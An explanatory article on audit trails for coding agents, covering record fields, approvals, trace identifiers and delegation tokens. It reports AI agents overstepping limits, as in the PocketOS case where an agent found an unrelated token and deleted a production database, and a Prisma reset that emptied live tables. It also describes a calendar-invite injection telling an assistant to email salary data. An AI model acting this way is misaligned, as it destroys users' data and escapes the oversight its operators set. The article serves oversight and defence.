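# Audit records for coding agents in staging and production: what to record and how to review it

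## Why a coding agent's calls need an audit trail

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by running commands and calling tools over many steps. It needs access to real systems, such as a code repository, a database or a cloud provider's control interface. An audit trail is the set of linked records from those systems that lets a person establish later which identity made each call, what the call accessed and what resulted. Administrators kept audit trails for people and automated scripts long before agents existed. Agents increase the need for them because the person who sets the task does not choose the individual commands and may never look at them.

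Most software teams separate staging from production. Staging is a copy of a service used for testing, and its failure should not affect real users or data. Production consists of the systems that serve real users and hold real data. Mistakes in staging do little harm, so a team can let an agent experiment freely there as long as the agent cannot also reach production. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, discovered that its agent could reach production.

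### The PocketOS deletion

The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by the company's founder, Crane. He wrote that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine staging task when it met a credential mismatch. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an API token, a string that shows a service that a program has permission to act, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request that deleted the volume holding the production database. Crane put the time at nine seconds. He believed that the backups were gone too, since Railway kept them in the same volume, and he fell back on a three-month-old copy while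 rental firms faced customers whose bookings they could not find.

Reports differ on the date of the deletion, but Friday 24 April is better supported. Crane wrote that it happened on a Friday afternoon and called 23 April "the day before our incident". Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also give the 24th. But Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, treated Sunday as the day after the incident, and Balinov, in *5 Lessons from the 9-Second AI Agent That Deleted a Production Database*, wrote "Friday, April 25", though the 25th was a Saturday. Both writers probably confused the date of the deletion with that of Crane's post, which he published on the 25th. A timestamp from Railway's own log would settle the date.

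Railway confirmed the central event. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that the request carried valid authentication and that Railway's API honoured it as it would a request from a command-line tool or an automated build pipeline. The token gave access to everything in the account. Deletions through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions through the API took effect at once. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee described the same difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

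Railway's account corrects Crane's on two points. Railway keeps separate off-site copies, so the data was not lost, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once his team connected with Crane, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. Crane also wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab listed narrower tokens, some of which a customer could restrict to one environment, though he conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Balinov's reading, which fits both accounts, is that Crane could have limited the token to an environment, but no Railway token could be limited to particular operations,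 such as managing domains.

The rest of the story depends largely on Crane's word, including the staging task, the mismatch, the search for a token and the claim that nobody had asked for a deletion. Abdelwahab repeated several of these points, but Railway had received a request that looked like any other, so the company probably learned from Crane that an agent had sent it. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* recounts how Crane later showed an interviewer the session log, the project's rules, the file with the token and Railway's deletion event on screen. That is better support than a post on X, but Crane is an interested party who chose what to show, and ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents.

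Much of the press coverage focused on weaker evidence, the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Futurism, a technology news site, rightly warned that Crane's account depended heavily on this explanation and was therefore not wholly reliable. A language model asked for a reason will produce a plausible one, whether or not it matches what led to the command. A reviewer can use such an explanation as a list of things to check against the session log and the provider's records, but not as a substitute for them.

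### Who called, and what the call reached

Press reports variously blamed Cursor, Claude and "the AI". A reviewer needs a separate name for each part. The model only produced text, including the text of a command. Cursor was the harness, the program around the model that carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The token was a credential, meaning a secret or signed token that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission. A run is one agent's continuous work on one task.

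Railway then had to attribute the call to a principal, which is the person, service or agent that a system identifies as the caller. Railway's *Audit Logs* documentation page lists three types of actor: a user, Railway's staff and Railway's own platform. It has no separate type for a customer's agent, so the PocketOS deletion would most likely have been logged as a user's action. Other providers have finer categories. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* allows searches by user, service account or API key. The *Audit Logs* page from Modal, which rents out computing power, distinguishes between users, service users and applications to which a user has granted access. These categories help only if the agent has its own credential, because the provider's log will attribute any call made with a person's credential to that person.

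The destination is the system and resource that a call reached, not the name the agent used for it. In its explanation, the agent wrote of deleting "a staging volume", but Abdelwahab called the same object a production volume. The request that both he and Crane reproduced did not show which description was correct, because it contained a token and an alphanumeric volume identifier but no environment name.

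An environment boundary consists of a rule about which environments a run may reach and what it may do there, and the technical barriers that enforce that rule. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, whoever configures a cloud environment sets the level of internet access for each run and supplies the keys and tokens that the agent can use. PocketOS relied mostly on the rule. Crane's project file contained instructions never to guess and not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but no technical barrier kept the agent from using a token that worked in production.

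A crossing is a call that reached a destination, or had an effect, outside the run's permitted environment. A second case shows why the definition includes effects. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post, and the facts rest on that developer's word. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems with the database's structure. The agent ran a comparison command from Prisma, a toolkit for managing databases, and gave the live database as the "shadow" copy, which Prisma empties and then rebuilds. The reset affected all 22 tables, and two of them disappeared because the outdated set of changes Prisma replayed did not include them.

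That agent did not need to find a stray token, since the developer had given it the access. The run was supposed to reach production, so a reviewer would need to ask whether the developer had ruled out emptying tables. Antipov mentions no such rule. Unless somebody wrote down a boundary before the run, a reviewer can establish that damage occurred but not whether the agent went beyond what was allowed.

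### Audit records, debugging logs and transcripts

An audit record is a structured entry about one call or one access decision, kept so that someone other than the programmer can later work out who did what. Programmers write debugging logs to help them find faults, and they add, reword and remove messages as the faults change. If a debugging log has no line about a deletion, that could mean the deletion never happened or that nobody thought to write a message for it.

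According to Modal's documentation, its audit log covers actions on a customer's workspace, such as deploying an application, creating a volume or revoking a token. It doesn't cover what happens inside containers, the isolated processes in which customers' code runs. An agent could therefore run hundreds of commands in a container without adding an entry to the audit log, as long as none of them changed the workspace itself.

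The transcript is the harness's log of the model's messages, stated reasoning, tool calls and tool results, and it is the fullest source on what led up to a call. In the PocketOS case, a reviewer would look there for the credential mismatch, the search through files and the discovery of the token. But the harness can log only what passed through it. Unless Railway's reply included the environment's name, the transcript would contain a deletion command and a success message, but nothing connecting the volume to production. Railway had that information. When it introduced its audit log in its *Feedback* thread, it promised customers a record of the event, the project and environment, the user and the time. A reviewer with only that log would know what was deleted, but not that an agent had been repairing something in staging at the time.

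A developer who approves each command before it runs at least has the chance to see it. In *Running auto mode in production*, a post on the Claude blog, Vorwerck (2026) reported that Claude Code's default setting now leaves that decision to a classifier, a program that evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful. She argues that approval by a person becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The change may well be worth it, but when something goes wrong, there may be nobody who remembers the command, and the investigation has to start from the records.

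### The three verdicts

A reviewer who has compared a run's records with its environment boundary can reach one of three verdicts:

- **Held.** The records cover the routes by which the run could have left its permitted environment, and they contain no call that succeeded in doing so.
- **Crossed.** At least one call reached a destination or had an effect outside the permitted environment.
- **Undetermined.** The records do not show which of the two happened, because they are missing, contradict one another or fail to identify the destination.

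A search for production calls returns nothing after a clean run, but it also returns nothing if the production log was switched off. Reviewers can therefore write "held" only if they have evidence that the log was on and covered the relevant calls. Without that evidence, the result is "undetermined", which does not mean that the run was probably clean.

If Crane's description of the task is right, the PocketOS incident is a clear case of an agent crossing from staging into production. Crane and Railway disagreed about a good deal, and he had already contacted lawyers, but both describe the deletion of a production volume. It was a crossing even if the agent mistook the volume for a staging one, though the reason for it affects the fix. A team that finds the agent mistook its target will change its labels and tokens, while a team that finds the agent deliberately got around a barrier has a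 more serious problem.

An attempt that a barrier blocked counts as "held". The barrier exists to stop such calls, and a call refused before anything was read or changed has no effect in production. The attempt still needs a record, as the PocketOS case shows. Had Railway refused the token, the team would have learned, without any harm to its customers, that its agent searches for credentials and that one was available in a file. Reviewers can also use a refusal to decide where to look next, because an agent that fails by one route may try another, and protection can differ between routes, as it did between Railway's dashboard and its API. Without records of refusals, reviewers can't distinguish a boundary that stopped forty attempts from one that was never tested. Modal's audit log lets customers check this by marking each action as a success or an error and letting them filter for everything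 that did not succeed.

To count an attempt as blocked, the reviewer needs evidence of the refusal, preferably from the system that refused. An error message alone is not enough, because a request can time out on the agent's side after the provider has carried out the deletion.

### A worked case

Suppose Dana, a developer, asks a coding agent to repair a database migration (a scripted change to a database's structure) that failed halfway through in staging. Dana's company keeps staging and production in separate cloud accounts. The harness gives the agent a credential for the staging account, and company rules allow the run to read and change staging but not to read or change production.

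The repository also contains an old deployment token for production. A release script once used it, nobody revoked it, and Dana does not know that it is there. Balinov recommends separate accounts, which stop a staging credential from giving access to production. That is a real improvement over the PocketOS arrangement, but it does not make it physically impossible for production credentials to exist in staging, as Balinov claims, because a token is text that anyone can leave in a file.

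An hour later the agent reports that the migration runs and the tests pass. It may never have opened the file with the token. It may have tried the token, and the production account refused it. Or the token may still have worked, and the agent used it to read the layout of the production tables, copied it into staging and changed nothing in production. The last case is a crossing, but Dana would see the same repaired migration in all three.

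## What one audit record should contain

Dana can tell the three cases apart only if she has an entry for each call that her agent made or tried to make. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a good starting point for what each entry should contain. Its control AU-3 requires every audit record to include six things: the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identities of the people, processes and objects involved. This wording dates from 2020 and is still current, since NIST's August 2025 update to AU-3 changed only the list of related controls.

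A record can meet all six requirements and still leave out most of what a reviewer of an agent needs. For the PocketOS deletion, an entry would comply if it contained the words "volume deleted", a time, a network address, the volume's identifier, the name of Crane's user account and the word "success". But that entry would leave out the agent, its staging task and any approval.

In an optional extension to AU-3, NIST suggests also recording the access rule that the system applied and the individual identities behind a group account. Both suit agents, which often share a service account. In the same passage, NIST warns that extra information can mislead reviewers, make it harder for them to find what they need, or expose personal data, so a team should be able to say what question each additional field helps answer.

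### What a coding agent adds

Each record should also include a run identifier, which groups the calls from one piece of work, and a task or ticket number, which links them to what a person asked for. It should include the model and harness versions because a change in either can change the agent's behaviour. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which coding harnesses running the same model differed by up to 40 times in the text they consumed per solved task. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot steers a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators cannot begin until they know which model version and prompt templates were live that day.

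The remaining additions describe the call: the tool's name, its arguments, the access decision and the rule behind it, any human approval, and the result. The tool's name isn't very useful on its own, because a coding agent can use the same "run command" tool to list a directory or delete a database.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and arrives at a similar list of seven items: the task or instruction behind the call, the authority the call relied on, its inputs, its outputs, the state of the delegation chain at that moment, the policy decision, and links to the earlier content that influenced the call. According to the paper, those links take the most resources to record and search. The list omits the model and harness versions, but the paper also suggests tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint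 of its model, system prompt and tools, which would capture much of the same information.

Shah and Kathrotia, who both work at Google, go further than logging tool calls. They also want a record each time the harness loads rule files, saves notes for later runs, restores an earlier state or condenses a long history into a summary. They call each such movement of information a state transfer. In tests they cite, the programs that condensed an agent's history kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints. If a summary dropped Dana's instruction to leave production alone, a log of tool calls would show the forbidden call but not that the agent had lost the instruction.

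Researchers replayed published agent runs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and the checker wrongly flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Commercial and open-source tracing tools do record timestamps, as well as the component that acted and an identifier for each tool call. However, they omit how much to trust the source of a piece of text, what a summary left out and how many times the agent has used an approval.

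### Testing which fields matter

Shah and Kathrotia tested their format on 240 artificial multi-step runs. Half were clean, and some of those included privileged actions that a user had approved. The other 120 contained planted faults, with 20 runs for each of six types: injected instructions with a forged source, constraints lost in summaries, stored notes that had gained undeserved authority, approvals reused after a rollback, incomplete rollbacks, and sub-agents exceeding their permissions. They measured how many faults each kind of record exposed and how often it identified the exact step where the fault began. The last three rows show results for the full record with one group of fields removed.

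| Records kept | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Causal step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Full, without the links between inputs and outputs | not reported | not reported | 48.3% |
| Full, without authorization and server-state fields | not reported | not reported | 65.0% |
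| Full, without comparisons of rewritten text | not reported | not reported | 83.3% |

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for following requests through software. Its traces produced so many false alarms because they held no lasting record of approvals, which made approved actions look the same as unapproved ones.

The researchers planted the types of fault that their records were designed to expose, which limits what can be concluded from the size of the gap. A reviewer cannot find a reused approval in a log that omits approvals, for example. The researchers also removed the authorization fields together with the fields on the state of the model's server, so it is unclear how much of the drop to 65% came from losing the approvals. No fault type consisted of an agent finding a credential and using it in another environment. The results support recording where an agent's inputs came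 from, since removing those links caused the largest drop, but they don't predict how often a reviewer would catch an agent crossing between environments.

The test is also evidence that such records take little time and storage. Most types of record took a median of 12 to 22 microseconds to write, and the average record was 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte for a thousand records. Full transcripts and checks that need a language model add further overhead.

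### A record for Dana's agent

Suppose that Dana's harness asks her before it runs any command that changes the structure of a table. The agent has written a repair script, Dana has approved it, and the harness has run it. The full record might look like this:

```json
{
  "run": "run-2291",
  "sequence": 87,
  "time": "2026-10-06T14:32:07.412Z",
  "event": "tool_call",
  "task": "DB-311: repair failed migration in staging",
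  "requested_by": "dana",
  "principal": "migration-agent",
  "credential": "staging-role-19",
  "model": "model-a, version 2026-09-14",
  "harness": "harness-b, version 4.2.1",
  "source": "sandbox-17, process 5521",
  "tool": "run_command",
  "arguments": "psql -h db.staging.internal -d bookings -f repair_0042.sql",
  "content_hash": "sha256:9b1e...c04d",
  "destination": "database bookings, staging account",
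  "decision": "allowed",
  "rule": "schema-change-needs-approval, version 6",
  "approval": {
    "id": "apr-204",
    "by": "dana",
    "time": "2026-10-06T14:31:52.906Z",
    "content_hash": "sha256:9b1e...c04d",
    "use": "1 of 1"
  },
  "outcome": "success",
  "result": "exit code 0; table reservations altered",
  "trace": "00-4e1f0c6b92d84a57b3a6e8d1705c2f9a-a1c3e5f708192b4d-01"
}
```

A hash is a short fingerprint of some text, and it changes if the text changes. Here the harness computes it from the command together with the script that the command names. The credential field holds a name for the credential and never the secret itself, and the harness must also strip secrets from the arguments. Each field answers a question that becomes unanswerable without it:

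| Field removed | Question the reviewer can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| run | Which other calls belonged to the same piece of work? |
| sequence | Is a record missing between this call and the last one? |
| task, requested_by | Did anyone ask for a change of this kind? |
| principal, credential | Whose authority did the call use, and was it the staging role or the old production token? |
| model, harness | Did an update come between this run and earlier ones that behaved differently? |
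| source | Which machine and process made the call? |
| tool, arguments | What did the agent try to do? |
| content_hash | Is the script now in the repository the one that ran? |
| destination | Which database did the script change? |
| decision, rule | Did a rule permit the call, or did nothing check it? |
| approval | Did Dana see this command before it ran? |
| outcome, result | Did the table change? |
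| trace | Which entry in the database's own log describes the same call? |

The credential and destination fields need particular care because a harness may copy their values from its configuration instead of observing what was used. If the repair script had picked up the old deployment token on its own, the harness could still have written "staging-role-19". A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the harness observed or copied each value.

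### Refused and failed calls

The record has separate fields for the decision and the outcome because a call can go wrong at either point. A rule may refuse the call, and nothing runs. If the call is allowed, the command may still fail, perhaps halfway through a script that has already changed two tables. If the connection drops before the reply arrives, the outcome is "unknown". A single field with the values "success" and "error" would not distinguish between a refusal, a partial change and a possible success.

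If a harness writes its record only when the result arrives, a crash while it is waiting leaves no trace of the call. The harness should record the decision before it sends the command and add the outcome afterwards. Reviewers can then find calls that need checking by looking for entries without an outcome.

NIST lists failed logons and failed accesses among the events that organisations should consider logging. It also accepts that a system able to record every failed file access may not normally do so because of the load, so a reviewer has to check that setting too.

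Surapani and colleagues trace one denied request. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant tries to read the salary record and then to send an email. A checkpoint outside the model blocks both calls because the user had only given the assistant permission to read a calendar, and the instruction came from an untrusted invitation. The resulting record contains the arguments with sensitive parts removed, the rule that matched, the untrusted source and the outcome. The user can then confirm the refusal or allow the call once.

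Without the rule and the source, the entry would show only that an assistant had tried to email salary data, and the reviewer might blame the user or the model. Recording the rule also lets a reviewer recognise a mistaken refusal. For example, if the rule that blocked Dana's agent had misclassified a staging database as production, the rule would need fixing.

### Tying an approval to the exact call

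An entry that reads "Dana approved" is weak evidence unless it shows what she approved. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the arguments of individual calls by default. In such a framework, a person who approves "run command" has in effect approved every command.

Even the full text of the command may not be enough. Dana saw a line that named `repair_0042.sql`, and the agent could have edited that file after she clicked, changing the command's effect without changing its text. In the sample record, the approval carries a hash of the command and the script as Dana saw them, and the call carries a hash of what the harness ran. If the two differ, the approval does not cover the call. NIST recommends using a checksum in a similar way for documents that one person reviews and a system later releases,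 so that nobody can alter the text in between.

An agent may repeat a step after an error or resume after a crash, so one approval can lead to several executions. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which this happened because the system issued a new single-use token each time. Running Dana's script twice might only produce an error, but a script that raised every price by 10% would wrongly raise them again, and both calls would carry a genuine approval. The fix in that work was to store a count of executions with the approval, outside the prompt, where a retry cannot reset it. The entry "1 of 1" in the sample records this count.

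The value of Dana's approval also depends on what the screen showed her. Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "allow this action?" hides the authority a person is granting. They would show the operation, the endpoint, the arguments, the kinds of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. They concede that nobody has settled how often to ask, because frequent prompts lead people to approve mechanically, while rare ones may come too late. Ojewale and colleagues want approvals and exceptions stored as separate entries, with their reasons and scope, because many organisations leave them in email threads. These measures wouldn't prove that Dana understood the script, but they would let a reviewer establish which text she accepted.

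### One identifier across systems

The harness writes one record of a call and the database or cloud provider writes another. A shared identifier lets a reviewer join them without guessing from the times. The usual format comes from *Trace Context* (2021), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for passing such an identifier between services in a header called `traceparent`. According to HexDocs' *Otel.Propagator.TextMap.TraceContext*, the value has four parts: a two-digit version, a trace ID of 32 hexadecimal digits, a parent ID of 16, and two digits of flags. Neither ID may be all zeros. The trace ID stays the same across all the services that handle a request, while the parent ID changes at each step, according to http.dev. A harness can give each run one trace ID and each tool call its own parent ID, as in the last line of Dana's record.

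This arrangement works less well for coding agents because so much of their work goes through a shell. The harness starts a shell, the shell starts `psql`, and `psql` connects to the database using a protocol that has no web headers. OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, a specification still in beta, covers part of that path by having the parent process put the identifier in an environment variable, a named value that the processes it starts can read. This works only if those processes look for the variable. Google Cloud tells developers that if no suitable library exists, their own application has to pass the identifier on. For the database connection, PostgreSQL lets a client set an application name, which the server can write to its log.

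A dropped identifier usually causes no error. Dapr, a toolkit for connecting services, creates a new trace ID when a request arrives without one, according to its *W3C trace context overview*. The reviewer then has two traces, one that ends at a shell command and another with no link back to it. Matching them means comparing times, addresses and credentials, which may not be enough if several agents shared a credential around the same time. A team can make matching easier by having the harness save the request ID that many providers return with a response. W3C has been working on a more general solution, and its *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) included plans for carrying trace information in responses as well as requests.

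OpenTelemetry warns that other code, and sometimes other users, can read environment variables, so the trace identifier must not contain anything sensitive. An agent with a shell can also replace the identifier or copy one from another run, so it helps a reviewer find matching records but does not prove who made a call. The flags at the end of the header control sampling, and many teams keep only a fraction of their traces to save money. A small fraction is enough to diagnose slow requests, but a discarded trace could be the one that recorded the crossing, so audit records need to be exempt from sampling.

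### Clocks and order

Suppose the harness recorded sending Dana's script at 14:32:07.412 and the database recorded receiving it at 14:32:07.198. The database cannot have received the script before the harness sent it, so the two clocks differ by at least 214 milliseconds. A reviewer who sorted the combined records by time would see the two events in the wrong order.

NIST asks organisations to record times in Coordinated Universal Time or with a stated offset from it, and to decide how precise the timestamps must be. An agent can make several calls within a second, so timestamps in whole seconds will not show their order. Organisations that combine records from several systems should also set the largest clock difference they will accept.

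Sequence numbers avoid the problem within one source, which is why Ojewale and colleagues want entries both timestamped and numbered. But two sources number their entries independently, so the reviewer has to rely on cause and effect to order entries across them. A request comes before its receipt, and the parent ID links the two.

The order of events matters most when it decides whether a call was permitted. Dana approved the script 14.5 seconds before it ran, a gap far larger than any likely clock error. If two clocks with a tolerance of 250 milliseconds had instead recorded an administrator revoking the old production token 100 milliseconds before the agent used it, a reviewer could not tell from the times which happened first. The reviewer would need the production account's own record of whether it accepted the token.

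## Identifying the principal behind a call

The production account's log would also identify a principal, but perhaps not the agent. A provider recognises a caller by the credential sent with the request. The log entry for a call by Dana's agent might therefore list Dana, an account that ten agents share, or a colleague whose token the agent found in a file. To work back from that name, a reviewer needs the delegation chain, the sequence of principals through which authority passed from the person who asked for the work to the process that made the call.

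### The links in the chain

Surapani and colleagues divide the principals into five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its subagents (further agents that it starts for parts of the task), and the endpoints of the tools. They count the organisation separately because a user can ask for something that company policy forbids. To trace one call, a reviewer also needs the harness, which often holds the credentials, and the account under which the call arrived. Suppose Dana's agent starts a subagent to check the repaired table:

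| Link | In Dana's run | Where a reviewer finds it | What can break the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Dana, who asked for DB-311 | Ticket and the harness's login record | A schedule starts the run, and no person appears |
| Harness | harness-b | Harness's start-up record | The agent calls a service without going through the harness |
| Run | run-2291 of migration-agent | Harness's records | The provider never receives the run identifier |
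| Subagent | run-2291-a, which checks the table | Harness's record of starting it | The subagent uses its parent's credential |
| Role or service account | staging-role-19 | Provider's record of issuing the credential | Many runs use the same account |
| Call | A query on the reservations table | Database's log | The database does not log queries |

Authority should not increase along a delegation chain. A subagent that checks a table only needs permission to read it. If the subagent succeeds in a call that its parent had no permission to make, the authority for that call cannot have come from delegation, and the reviewer should look for another source, such as a stray credential.

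Surapani and colleagues also point out that delegation can branch and merge. If two agents give instructions to a third, two people may have asked for the resulting call. A harness that stores only one parent for each agent would record only one of those people.

### Four ways to give an agent access

The simplest arrangement is to let the agent use the developer's own credential. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, a reference page for the audit log of Amazon's cloud platform, includes a sample entry for a request by a user called Alice. The entry gives the identity type, her account number and her user name, which would all be the same if an agent had used her credential. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* warns of the same confusion when agents use people's tokens at services such as Salesforce. Auth0 has an interest in the problem because it sells identity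 software, but Amazon's sample supports the warning.

A shared service account, which is an account for software instead of a person, at least separates programs from people. Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts* shows that when a program signs in with such an account's key, its log entry contains the account's email address and the key's name. If eight agents use one key, their entries all contain the same address and key name. A team that does not want to manage eight accounts can still give each agent its own key to the shared account.

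If each agent has its own identity, the log entry contains "migration-agent", and nobody will mistake the call for Dana's own work. But if three developers run that agent at once, their calls will look alike.

Issuing a short-lived token for each run lets a reviewer tell which run made a call. When run-2291 starts, the harness obtains a token that carries the run's identifier and expires after, say, 15 minutes. The expiry time also helps the reviewer, because a provider that enforces it would have rejected the token an hour later. This works only if the provider copies the identifier into its log or the team keeps its own list of which run received which token.

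| Credential | Identity in the provider's log | What the reviewer must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's own | dana | Whether Dana or an agent made the call |
| Shared service account | deploy-tools, perhaps with a key name | Which agent and run made the call, and who asked |
| Separate agent identity | migration-agent | Which run made the call, and who asked |
| Token for one run | migration-agent, run-2291 | Who asked, unless the token also names Dana |

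### A token that names the person and the agent

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used framework for giving an application limited access to a service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends it with a way to trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the specification as RFC 8693.

The specification distinguishes impersonation from delegation. An agent that impersonates Dana receives some or all of her rights, and the receiving system cannot tell the agent from Dana. If Dana delegates to the agent, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token normally names both.

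To get a token of this kind, the harness sends the authorization server (the service that issues tokens) a subject token representing Dana and an actor token representing the agent. The harness can also specify where it will use the new token and request specific permissions. The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy and issues the new one.

Without an actor token, the harness can obtain only impersonation. Even with one, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both parties, so a team should decode a token from its own system to check. For Dana's run, the decoded token might look like this:

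```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://db-admin.staging.example.com",
  "nbf": 1791297000,
  "exp": 1791297900,
  "scope": "schema.read schema.write",
  "sub": "dana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://agents.example.com",
    "sub": "migration-agent/run-2291"
  }
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the issuer, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept the token. The two numbers limit the token's use to between 14:30 and 14:45 UTC on 6 October 2026. The "sub" (subject) field identifies Dana, whose authority the token carries, and "act" (actor) identifies the agent using it. The second "iss" identifies the naming scheme the agent's name belongs to, since two companies could each have a "migration-agent".

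Issuers typically sign such tokens so the receiving service can check that nobody has altered them. The signature doesn't prove that Dana asked for a particular command, because this token would allow any change to the staging tables for 15 minutes. It also doesn't prove that the agent sent the request. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, so another process that copied this one could make calls and the log would attribute them to run-2291.

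A token may also contain "may_act", which names a party allowed to act for the subject. An authorization server can check it when deciding whether to grant an exchange. Finding the agent's name there shows that the agent could have received Dana's authority, but doesn't show that it did.

Exchanging a token does not normally cancel the original. If the harness leaves Dana's original token where the agent can read it, the agent can use it for some calls instead of the new one. The original has no "act" field, so the log would attribute those calls to Dana alone. A team that adopts token exchange therefore also needs to keep the original tokens out of the agent's environment.

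Many systems make the related mistake of inferring which agent made a call from the OAuth client identifier. That identifies the registered application, and one registration can serve many agents, so the inference often fails. To address this, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes that every "act" field should state its naming scheme, as the sample does, and preferably also the type of actor, such as "ai_agent". The proposal is an individual draft, and a provider may never support it.

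### What nested "act" fields prove

Suppose the subagent exchanges the token for one of its own. The new token still has Dana as its subject, but one "act" field now contains another:

```json
"act": {
  "sub": "table-checker/run-2291-a",
  "act": {
    "sub": "migration-agent/run-2291"
  }
}
```

The outermost name belongs to the current actor, and deeper names belong to earlier ones. A reviewer can read the whole delegation chain from Dana to the subagent in one token, but it is easy to trust that chain too much. According to Jones and colleagues, the receiving service must base its access decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. The earlier actors are "informational only", so the service may never have checked that migration-agent exists.

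McGuinness states that including earlier actors in a new token does not mean the issuer independently authenticated them. The issuer may have copied their names from the token it received. According to a separate IETF draft (2026), RFC 8693 has no standard method for preserving and validating the path across a series of exchanges.

The nested fields are therefore good evidence of what the latest issuer wrote but weaker evidence of what happened before. An exchange that used impersonation could have dropped an actor from the list without leaving a visible gap. The same agent may also appear twice if it exchanged its token once to change the destination and again to reduce its permissions. To confirm the chain, a reviewer needs the authorization server's record of each exchange.

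### How three providers record the chain

A token that lists everyone involved in a call is of little use to a reviewer if the receiving system saves only one of the names. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Kubernetes (software for running containers across many machines) all have fields for more than one identity, but they fill in those fields under different conditions.

| Log | Identity that the provider checked permissions for | Identity behind it |
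|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail | Role in `sessionIssuer` | `sourceIdentity` |
| Google Cloud audit log | Service account in `principalEmail` | `serviceAccountDelegationInfo` |
| Kubernetes audit event | `impersonatedUser` | `user` |

#### AWS CloudTrail

An AWS role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. The `sessionIssuer` field contains the role, which may be the same for every agent in a company. To find out who took on the role, a reviewer needs the source identity, a text value that an administrator can require at that point. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change the value during the session, and it persists if the caller uses the role to take on another. Dana's harness could take on the staging role with "dana.run-2291" as its source identity. A shortened entry for a later call would look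 like this:

```json
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/staging-role-19/migration-agent",
  "sessionContext": {
    "sessionIssuer": {
      "type": "Role",
      "userName": "staging-role-19"
    },
    "attributes": {
      "creationDate": "2026-10-06T14:30:02Z"
    },
    "sourceIdentity": "dana.run-2291"
  }
}
```

The last part of the `arn` line is the session name, which the harness set to the agent's name. One entry now contains the person, the run, the agent and the role.

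The weakness of source identity is that AWS does not control what callers enter. One of its sample policies accepts only "Saanvi" and "Diego", but it would not stop Saanvi from entering "Diego" if she could set the value herself. In the sample, the company's login system sets the value, so she can't. For users who take on a role directly, another sample policy requires the value to match their AWS user name. The harness should set the value for an agent and give it only the resulting temporary credential, because an agent that also had the harness's own credential could start a new session under a different name.

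CloudTrail does not capture the source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of someone who signed in through a company login. If Dana signs in that way and her agent asks a service to rebuild a database, the rebuild could appear under the service's name, and the reviewer would have to find the earlier request that triggered it.

When a principal assumes a role in another account, AWS logs the request for temporary credentials in both the calling account and the account that owns the role. A reviewer who suspects that an agent moved from the staging account to production can therefore look for the request in either account's logs. Later calls made with the role take place in the account that owns it.

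#### Google Cloud

Google Cloud's audit log records both identities when a person uses short-lived credentials to act as a service account. In Google's sample, a user creates a message topic this way, and the log entry contains both the user and the service account. If authority passed through several identities, the entry lists them in their original order, as the *AuditLog* field reference guarantees. Google logs the creation of the credentials separately, and only if an administrator has enabled Data Access logs for its identity service.

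The chain is harder to follow when Dana attaches a service account to a virtual machine. Google's log records her identity when she creates the machine, but code running on it then uses the service account's identity. To connect a call by that code to Dana, a reviewer has to find the log entry for the machine's creation, which may be months old. Even that entry doesn't show whether she asked for what an agent later did on the machine.

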